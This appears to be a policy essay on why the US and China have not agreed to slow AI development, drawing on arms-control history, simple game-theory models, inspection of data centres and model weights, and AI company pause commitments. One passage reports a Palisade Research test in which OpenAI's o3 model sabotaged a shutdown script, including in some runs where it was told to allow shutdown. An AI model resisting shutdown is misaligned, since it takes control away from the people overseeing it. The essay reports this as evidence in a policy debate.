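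Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces this partly to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which left officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or keep it in second place. They also have a more recent reason to be wary. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to shift the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union in the treaty talks of the 1980s and early 1990s. American negotiators sought to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers but not their own strengths in high technology.

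People in both the US and China have suggested slowing AI down, and some experts in each country have dismissed the other side's suggestions as a performance. Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of pausing AI development. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, have called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China expresses such concerns "to make the Americans look bad", and does not take them as a sign that China is falling behind.

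### Inspectors who learn too much

If inspection were certain to catch cheating, a state would not need to trust its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom rely on inspection in this way because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another might monitor it. Each knows the other's strength from the start, so no offer can make either look weak, yet agreements can still fail. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the state that might arm will keep a deal when

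(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side of the formula is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

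Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need at least a 33% chance of catching it. If its chance of success is 20%, they need at least an 88% chance of catching it. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore requires much closer inspection.

Inspection also has an upper limit, because past a certain point the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. If that point came at a 60% chance of detection, the slower weapon in the example would allow a deal at any chance between 33% and 60%, while the faster weapon would allow none. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal that relies on inspection is that the least openness that deters cheating must not exceed the most that the inspected state can safely permit. States avoid this problem where spies and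 satellites can detect cheating well enough without inspectors.

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union first failed and then succeeded in negotiating an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, people in the American debate nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

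The United States and the Soviet Union, which signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, solved this problem by limiting what inspections revealed. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers devised a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. It showed inspectors whether a missile was banned and very little else.

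Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would learn. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military without much affecting the balance of power. In later work, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that changes of leader and other domestic upheavals can make arms control between adversaries possible.

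The general also objected out of fear of looking weak, but he was worried about the inspections rather than the offer. British officials had the same worry in the early 1930s, when their stocks of war material were dangerously low. They feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A government may therefore be confident enough to propose a limit on AI but refuse to let anyone verify it, because inspectors would find its programme less impressive than its rivals believe.

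### Data centres and model weights

The largest data centres are easy to spot and slow to build, which makes them easier to monitor than most military technology. In the United States private companies own them, and Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that inspectors would come across fewer state secrets there than on a military base. But counting data centres does not show what their chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so an inspector checking a limit on training would have to tell the two apart.

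The AI equivalent of the factory-gate scanner would be a device that reported only how much computing went into training. The inspected company would have to trust that the device revealed nothing else, and the rival government would have to trust that nobody could fool it. An international umpire could collect the reports, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman agree that a trusted third party could solve the problem, but note that the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, which Chinese officials would presumably remember.

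A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are much harder to open to inspection than a missile. An inspector who examines a missile may learn how to counter it, but one who copies the weights has the model. Safety tests raise a milder version of the same problem. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that the data used to monitor AI safety is hard to separate from information that matters for AI development. The two countries could protect their secrets by agreeing on common tests and keeping the results to themselves, but then neither would have proof that the other's models had passed.

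Speed makes cheating more tempting. If the best Chinese models are three to nine months behind, an undetected violation lasting half a year could erase the American lead. In the model this means a high λ, which requires close inspection. Sullivan adds that algorithms are much harder to count than warheads, and that the line between civilian and dangerous uses is less clear for AI than for nuclear technology.

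A broader limit would be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to tell a civilian truck from an army truck. The sacrifice would have been enormous. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to restrain a military competition without giving up the civilian benefits of the same technology. A cap on all very large training runs would spare inspectors from judging what each model is for, but it would also delay medical and scientific uses.

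Inspection therefore looks like a serious but perhaps manageable obstacle to a cap on computing at large sites. It looks close to prohibitive for any agreement that requires a rival's inspectors to handle model weights.

### The argument that a deal would be a mistake

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, would oppose a deal even if proposing one made nobody look weak. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), they argue that China favours international controls because it intends to break them. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies don't. Because China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, they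 say, it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

They consider verification almost impossible because a single model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no difference. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years, and conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) makes a similar case against a century of arms control.

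Much of this argument depends on verification. If both countries slow down equally, the United States stays ahead. China can narrow the lead only by cheating, which adequate monitoring would reveal. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two legal systems differ, and the United States would probably need to monitor China more closely than China would need to monitor the United States. That is a reason to demand better inspection and to refuse a deal without it.

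Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also needs monitoring. They want strict controls on chips, including those already in use, and on access to them through the cloud. A government that could enforce such controls would know a great deal about who had advanced chips and where, and an inspector checking a cap on training would need much the same information. Dodge and Hochberg also describe gaps in the present controls, citing a fraud case in Singapore and Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They could answer that controls with gaps still slow China down, whereas a treaty with gaps restrains only the side that complies. That is a fair reply, but it undercuts their claim that computing power can't be inspected or capped at all.

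The historical record is also more mixed than they suggest. They describe the Soviet Union as a habitual cheat that gained from American restraint. In Cameron's nearly opposite account of the strategic arms talks, the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American position. This should reassure an American sceptic, but it also gives Chinese officials another reason to stay away from talks.

The best reply is that an American lead does not remove every danger. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI. But a model that resists shutdown could also do harm in an American laboratory, and keeping chips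 from China would not prevent that. Their conclusion holds if a Chinese lead is by far the greatest danger. For anyone who thinks losing control of the technology is a comparable danger, a verified limit could be worth some loss of advantage.

People who accept Dodge and Hochberg's argument would reject a limit on AI no matter how the proposal looked, even if China asked first and everyone admired the president for considering it.

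### Telling the obstacles apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would make agreement easier.

| Main obstacle | What should help if this is the explanation |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking weak | The other side asks first, or the public never hears of the offer |
| Distrust of the proposer | A neutral party proposes the same terms |
| Exposure to inspectors | A monitoring device that reveals less |
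| Real advantage | A change in who expects to win |

Public statements are poor evidence for choosing among these explanations. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and thereby give it the moral high ground. In 1964, for example, it publicly proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections in both countries, but officials privately concluded that inspections of some production facilities would not be in the American interest.

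Private records are more informative than public statements. In a secret 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The CIA had no audience to impress, so the concern was probably genuine. North Vietnamese leaders were just as frank among themselves about their fear of looking weak. Mastro studied wars and looked for fear of weakness, while Coe and Vaynman studied arms control and looked for fear of exposure, so it is not surprising that each found what they were looking for. A fairer comparison would count how often officials in one set of internal records gave each reason for refusing.

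A refusal at a closed meeting is weaker evidence of motive than an internal memo. Fear of looking weak to voters and investors can't explain it, because they aren't watching, but the rival is present and may still take agreement as a sign of weakness. China's reported refusal in Geneva, for example, suggests that the chip controls mattered to Beijing, though the delegation could also have raised them as an excuse.

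Accepting a request for limits should hurt a government's image less than proposing them, so how a government responds when someone else asks first is another useful test. In September 2026, Beijing could have told its public that the Americans were asking for a slowdown, but it did not take the opportunity. This is some evidence that fear of looking weak was not the only thing holding China back. The evidence is limited because the request came from company executives and President Trump had rejected it, so there was no offer from the American government to accept.

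The two governments have not begun negotiating an AI slowdown, so inspection cannot yet have caused talks to break down. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that both sides have to be open to an arms control agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it. Officials may be deciding not to start talks because they expect inspection to be a problem, in which case their internal papers should be about data centres and stolen weights. If those papers are mostly about how an offer would look, concern about image is the likelier explanation. The clearest evidence of that concern would be a government that rejected a plan in public and then accepted the same terms in private.

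## Offers that bind only if others join

A government that expects its rival to keep racing can still offer to slow down, as long as the promise binds only if the rival accepts the same limit. A simple game shows what such an offer achieves. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race, and each values the outcomes as follows.

| A government's choice | If the other side restrains | If the other side races |
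|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other side restrains. Unconditional restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better than racing only if p is above two thirds, and officials in Washington or Beijing seem unlikely to put it that high.

If the other side refuses a conditional offer, both sides keep racing and the proposer still gets 2, rather than the 0 from restraining alone. Let q be the chance that the other side accepts and c the harm to the proposer's image from asking. The offer is worth 4q + 2(1 − q) − c and silence is worth 2, so the offer is better than silence when q is greater than c/2. If c is 0.5, a one in four chance of acceptance is enough to break even. Without the condition, the same harm would raise the required chance that the other side restrains itself from 67%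 to 83%.

Making an offer conditional on others joining removes the risk of exploitation, but c is still in the formula. A proposer who refuses to move first is hard to call naive, but observers who already think the proposer is behind or tired of the contest can still believe it. If c reaches 2, the offer is not worth making even if others are certain to accept it.

These payoffs also assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to winning. If winning is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would like to sign the agreement and then break it. Suppose a side that cheats gets 5 until it is caught and 2 afterwards. Cheating then beats a steady 4 only if it stays hidden for more than two thirds of the agreement's life, or 16 months of a two-year pause. That threshold may be too high for AI, since a lead gained by cheating could last after the cheating is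 discovered. The offer must therefore remain conditional on the other side's compliance after the signing, which brings back the problems of inspection.

### Hughes names the ships

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference. His audience expected a speech of welcome, but he proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships for ten years and scrap 66 of the large warships they had or were building. He began with 30 American ships, totalling 845,740 tons. Half were still under construction, and the country had already spent over $300 million on those. He then named 19 British ships and 17 Japanese ones.

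Hughes's offer to scrap ships looked strong mainly because the United States was the country best able to keep building them. The United States would also give up the most tonnage, but it would scrap nothing until the others agreed. Because Hughes named the ships, each delegation could work out who would lose what. Tsar Nicholas's 1898 proposal for an arms freeze, by contrast, was in general terms and came from Russia, which could not afford to keep up.

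The American position was partly a bluff. Congress had become reluctant to pay for the new fleet, so Hughes may have been trading away ships the navy would never have received. The other governments could follow that debate in the newspapers, but they knew the United States had the money and shipyards to finish the ships if Congress changed its mind.

The treaty of February 1922 fixed the three battleship fleets at a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. During the bargaining, American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would accept the lower figure. This gave Hughes a much better idea of whether his offer would be accepted than anyone proposing a limit on AI is likely to have.

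### NATO deploys and negotiates

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 the NATO governments decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and they coupled this threat with an offer to Moscow of talks on limiting such weapons. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile, a proposal that became known as the zero option.

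Moscow refused to give up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for missiles that NATO only planned to deploy. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had thought it absurd to expect Moscow to agree. NATO began its deployment in November 1983 despite huge protests, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Negotiations resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

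The NATO offer was hard to mistake for fatigue because it set a date for deploying missiles if the Soviets refused, and NATO went ahead when they did. Reagan's reputation as a hawk presumably helped too. It is less clear how much the threat contributed to the treaty, since the change of Soviet leader may have mattered as much as the missiles. Three leaders held office without accepting the zero option, and deployment had been under way for over three years when a fourth agreed to it.

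### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic began with an unconditional promise and later made it conditional. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

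The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had promised to accept that outcome, which is the zero in the game, and withdrew the promise when the outcome began to look likely. Its stated reason was the risk of being exploited, and nothing in the policy suggests that it feared looking weak.

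An appendix contains the conditional promises that replaced the old one. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

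None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. In April, Anthropic partly addressed this gap with wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that allows for a pause in other circumstances and says the company would "strongly consider" one to make its models safer. The July edition keeps that wording. But Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, and considering a pause is much weaker than promising one. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, so a competitor that wanted to take up the offer could not be sure that Anthropic would accept its evidence.

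In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The question is fair because each company's willingness to stop depends on how likely it thinks the others are to stop, and the company most closely associated with safety had just made that seem less likely. But if Anthropic would have abandoned its old promise under pressure anyway, competitors are better off knowing.

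### Everyone would, if everyone did

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July he proposed a standards body. If it found major risks in a new model, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

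Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek to coordinate with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also made a more limited commitment, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

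If the leaders of three laboratories would each slow down provided the others did, their failure to do so is partly a matter of logic. Two companies that each promise "I will stop once you have stopped" can both keep their word while racing forever. A promise to stop on 1 March if the other signs by then avoids this problem, because neither has to go first. Hughes's plan also avoided it, since the three navies would scrap their ships together. But signing such a contract would expose American companies to the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

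A company also has to be able to tell whether the condition has been met. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees eventually signed, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress across the whole frontier. Shengjia Zhao, a signatory, added that this "works only if it is done internationally".

### The December statement

On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei applied the condition to countries. He wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause on its own, but that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) also quotes his view that the chances of such a pause were very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try".

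Anthropic's CEO thought another outcome more realistic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Advanced democracies would adopt security and export controls that constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Development would then slow without an agreement, and neither government would have to ask the other for anything.

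A week earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build it first. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to a pause that China does not join. But a Chinese official who read both could reasonably wonder how much he wanted his offer to succeed.

Beijing neither accepted nor refused when a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 December whether China agreed to coordinated measures to slow AI. Yicai, a Chinese financial news site, reports that spokeswoman Mao Ning said China had noted the remarks and supported discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. She also called for prompt improvements to measures that stop AI from getting out of control. Her reply was milder than the ministry's complaint in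 September about fear-mongering. The ministry may have objected less to an offer that would bind both countries than to an essay that also asked for chip controls. A different spokesperson and the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for late September could also explain the change in tone.

Listeners sometimes miss the condition in such an offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter repeatedly proposes a verified agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. It then quotes real advocates to show that they ask for a mutual pause. Pause AI, which it calls the biggest activist group in the area, wants a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI, writes that he does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson's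 September warnings about a moratorium took much the same form as the opponent's replies in the dialogue.

News coverage in December preserved the condition better. Betz (2026) put it in the headline of a Fox Business article, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, for an audience that is probably quick to suspect weakness towards China. Amodei had made the condition easy to report by rejecting outright a pause by America alone. A proposer who wants people to remember the condition would do well to state it that bluntly, though a flat refusal to stop alone may also please people who don't want to stop at all.

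### Treaties that wait for signatures

A treaty's rules on entry into force can make restraint conditional by specifying who must ratify it before it binds anyone. In the dialogue, David Krueger, a speaker at protests for an AI pause, suggests reaching an international pause in steps. Company leaders would agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China would do the same, and other countries would follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft text for a treaty that would postpone the development of AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades, and a plan for reaching the agreement in stages.

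Waiting for every important country to join protects those that sign, but it also lets any one of the important countries block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. Even if each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10%. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, but not by France or China, and it took effect in less than two years.

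An AI treaty could take effect once just the United States and China join, since their companies make nearly all the most capable models. Amodei's phrase "truly global" is ambiguous about which countries must join. It could mean every country able to train such a model, a condition that is demanding but possible to meet, or every country in the world, which would let any government block the pause by staying out.

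### Chip controls as bargaining strength

Some supporters of American export controls on chips argue that a mutual pause depends on those controls. They say that a country agrees to stop when it would otherwise be losing a race, and that China would have less reason to sign if the United States first gave up its advantage in computing and China could race on equal terms. If the controls reduced China's payoff from mutual racing in the game from 2 to 1, a pause worth 4 would gain China 3 instead of 2.

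But this works only if the United States lifts the controls when the pause begins. If they stay in force and reduce the value of the pause to China from 4 to 3, China's gain from pausing is back to 2 and the controls have added no incentive to pause. NATO's missiles were useful in bargaining because NATO was willing to remove them. In his November essay, Amodei instead wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His supporters could reply that the controls would do China less harm during a pause on training, because advanced chips would matter less. That is true of a complete pause, but much less so of the slower pace he prefers.

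The main objection is that the controls feed distrust. Critics say the United States already has plenty of leverage but lacks China's confidence in its intentions. Washington introduced the controls in 2022 without any plan for a pause, so Beijing has little reason to see them as a step towards one. In September, as Castillo and Chan report, Amodei warned that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. An official in Beijing could conclude that Washington would use any agreement to lock in its advantage.

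Both arguments fit into the same calculation. Let h be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would honour a pause. If an honoured pause is worth 4 to China and a broken one is worth 0, signing is worth 4h. Without chip controls, racing is worth 2, so Beijing signs if h is above 50%. With controls that end when the pause begins, racing is worth 1, so Beijing signs if h is above 25%. The controls therefore help as long as they do not destroy too much trust. If they reduced h from 60% to 40%, Beijing would still sign, but if they reduced it to 20%, Beijing would refuse even though it was losing the race.

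Nobody has measured h, but China's reported refusal to discuss AI safety in Geneva until Washington lifted the controls offers a hint. It suggests that the controls have value in bargaining, but that keeping them in place can prevent bargaining from starting. Easing them as inspectors confirm each stage of a pause would use this leverage without giving it all up at once.

### Offers meant to fail

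A government risks little by announcing a condition that nobody expects the other side to meet. In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), a study of American and Soviet negotiations after the Second World War, John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that each side proposed plans with wide public appeal that contained at least one clause the other had to reject. This clause, which they called the "joker", let the proposer blame the other side for the failure and continue arming.

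The opening American and Soviet proposals on atomic weapons in 1946 would each have taken effect only if the other side agreed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would accept international control and inspection and give up its veto over punishment for violations, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs first, and the details of control would be settled later. Each government could present itself as the one that wanted to abolish the bomb.

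An offer that the other side might well accept is better evidence of sincerity than one that it will almost certainly refuse. Suppose that a proposer who does not want a deal gains 0.5 in public credit if the other side refuses, loses 2 if it accepts, and loses 0.2 in image by asking in either case. If q is the chance of acceptance, a bluff is worthwhile only when 0.5(1 − q) − 2q is greater than 0.2, so a bluffer will keep quiet unless q is below 12%.

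By this standard, Amodei's December statement proves little, since he rated China's chances of joining as very low. A sincere proposer would also hesitate at such odds unless the harm to their image was tiny. With a 3% chance of acceptance, for example, the offer is worthwhile in the original game only if that harm, c, is below 0.06. Amodei may have expected the statement to do him no harm, or even to help him by showing that he was both reasonable and firm towards China.

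His company's actions are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic had just delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly measures how much longer he thinks a company should wait than Anthropic was ready to wait alone. This is consistent with a willingness to slow down more if others did, although a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might also have chosen 14 days.

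Even an offer that looks designed to be refused can be useful. Many people thought the zero option was such an offer, but when Gorbachev accepted its terms, Reagan signed. Refusing would have been awkward after he had publicly asked for zero for six years. Repeating an offer makes it harder to withdraw, but not impossible. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what Western governments had been proposing, including ceilings on troop numbers. That September, the United States placed a reservation on all its earlier positions.

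An offer to limit AI would be more credible if it had most of the following features:

- It names what each side would give up, as Hughes named ships. For AI, this could be particular training runs, or a ceiling on the computing power used in any one run.
- It comes from someone who can carry it out. Amodei can stop Anthropic's training but cannot commit the United States, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown.
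- It specifies what evidence would satisfy the condition, and an outsider judges that evidence.
- Both sides begin on the same date, so neither has to go first.
- The proposer has started preparing to comply, for instance by letting evaluators in or installing monitoring equipment in its own data centres.
- The proposer has said what it will do if the other side refuses, and is visibly able to do it.
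- It contains no demand that the proposer would reject if the other side made it.

The last of these is the best protection against a joker, but it is demanding, because a United States that proposed inspecting Chinese data centres would have to open its own to inspectors too. Beijing's preference for the United Nations could also be a joker, since Johnson has already rejected an international agency for AI.

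A government that suspects that an offer is a bluff can test it by accepting it, or by accepting one part and asking for details of the rest. The Soviet Union did roughly this in 1955, and within four months it learned that the United States would not stand by its earlier positions. Mao Ning could have asked Washington whether it supported Amodei's condition. Asking would have committed China to nothing, and a negative answer would have shown that the American government had made no offer.

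## Small unilateral steps that invite a reply

A conditional offer takes effect only if the other side accepts it. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood argued that a government could start reducing tensions on its own, as long as its first steps would do it little harm if the rival ignored them. In an arms race, each side takes unilateral steps to build weapons and the other responds. Osgood wanted to run that process in reverse, and called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

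1. The government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, and describes each one before taking it.
2. It takes the first step on the date it gave, even if the rival has promised nothing. The rival should be able to see that it has done so.
3. It keeps enough force to retaliate. If the rival takes advantage of a step, the government responds just firmly enough to restore the earlier position.
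4. It invites a reply but does not demand one, and lets the rival choose what form the reply takes. It carries on for a while even if none comes.
5. If the rival does reply, the next step is as large as the reply or slightly larger.

A government can answer the charge of naivety by keeping the power to retaliate. Announcing the series of steps in advance should also make it look firmer, because a step on a published schedule is harder to mistake for a concession to the rival's pressure.

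Small steps limit what the proposer can lose, but the damage to its image may not shrink in proportion. Suppose a large step gains the proposer 4 if the rival matches it, loses 2 if the rival doesn't, and harms the proposer's image by 0.5 either way. The proposer breaks even when the chance of a match is 42%. A step one tenth the size would gain 0.4 or lose 0.2. If the harm to image also fell to a tenth, or 0.05, the break-even chance would stay at 42%. But opponents can mock a small concession almost as easily as a large one. If the harm fell only to 0.2, the proposer would need a 67% chance of a match to break even.

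A cautious government might still prefer the small step, because its worst outcome is a loss of 0.4 instead of 2.5. Osgood's advance announcement could also help, since a leader who explains the whole series at the start may get most of the mockery over with at once.

### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists tested these ideas with students playing versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick (1968) used a game in which players could keep missiles or convert them into factories. Some students unknowingly played against a preset strategy instead of a person. One strategy copied the student's last move, and another was slightly more conciliatory than that. Students cooperated more when playing against either strategy than pairs of real students did with each other.

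Svenn Lindskold ran a longer series of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. He and Michael Collins reported in 1978 that an opponent who followed Osgood's rules, including the announcements, drew more cooperation than one who copied the other player's last move. This held for groups as well as individuals. In later experiments, the method also drew cooperation from some players who had started out competitive.

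When Gerald Shure and colleagues (1965) had students play against a pacifist who refused to hit back, most of them exploited him. In experiments that gave one player more power to punish than the other, conciliatory gestures tended to work better when they came from a player at least as powerful as the opponent. This supports the fear of looking weak, because it suggests that people respond less generously to the same gesture when a weaker party makes it.

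The students had little at stake, had no generals or voters to satisfy, and could see immediately whether the other player had disarmed. The experiments are fair evidence that people will often reciprocate a clear, limited gesture, but they can't show whether a government would do so when it suspects cheating or would rather win.

### Kennedy and the atmosphere

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States gave up little at the time, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, the Soviet Union had stopped in December, and both could go on testing underground. Kennedy said that the declaration was no substitute for a treaty but might help to achieve one, and announced that American, British and Soviet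 negotiators would meet in Moscow.

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within five days, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he was halting production of strategic bombers, according to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode as a test of ideas like Osgood's. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which removed the long dispute over inspections. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Some Republicans accused Kennedy of being soft on Moscow, but the Senate approved the treaty in September.

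The episode follows Osgood's procedure closely, but Kennedy's pledge was one of several things pushing the two sides toward a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and he had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The pledge probably made a treaty easier to reach, but the two sides might have reached one without it.

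### Nixon and the germs

President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, saying that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In public he stressed that their effects would be unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. His government had also concluded that biological weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might copy American work on them. Few people called the decision weak, since the United States kept its nuclear arsenal.

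The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty banning both biological and chemical weapons. It dropped that demand in March 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention did not provide for inspections. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders secretly enlarged their biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

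Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, reported that American double agents had encouraged such suspicions by feeding Moscow false information about secret weapons work. If so, one part of the American government was undermining another part's attempt to reassure Moscow.

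The United States lost little militarily by being deceived, because it had given up weapons it didn't want. For the same reason, its renunciation gave Soviet officials only weak evidence that Washington would give up anything it valued.

### Gorbachev stops testing alone

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more when he announced on 29 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests, including those underground, from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. He extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, and the Soviet Union did not resume testing until February 1987.

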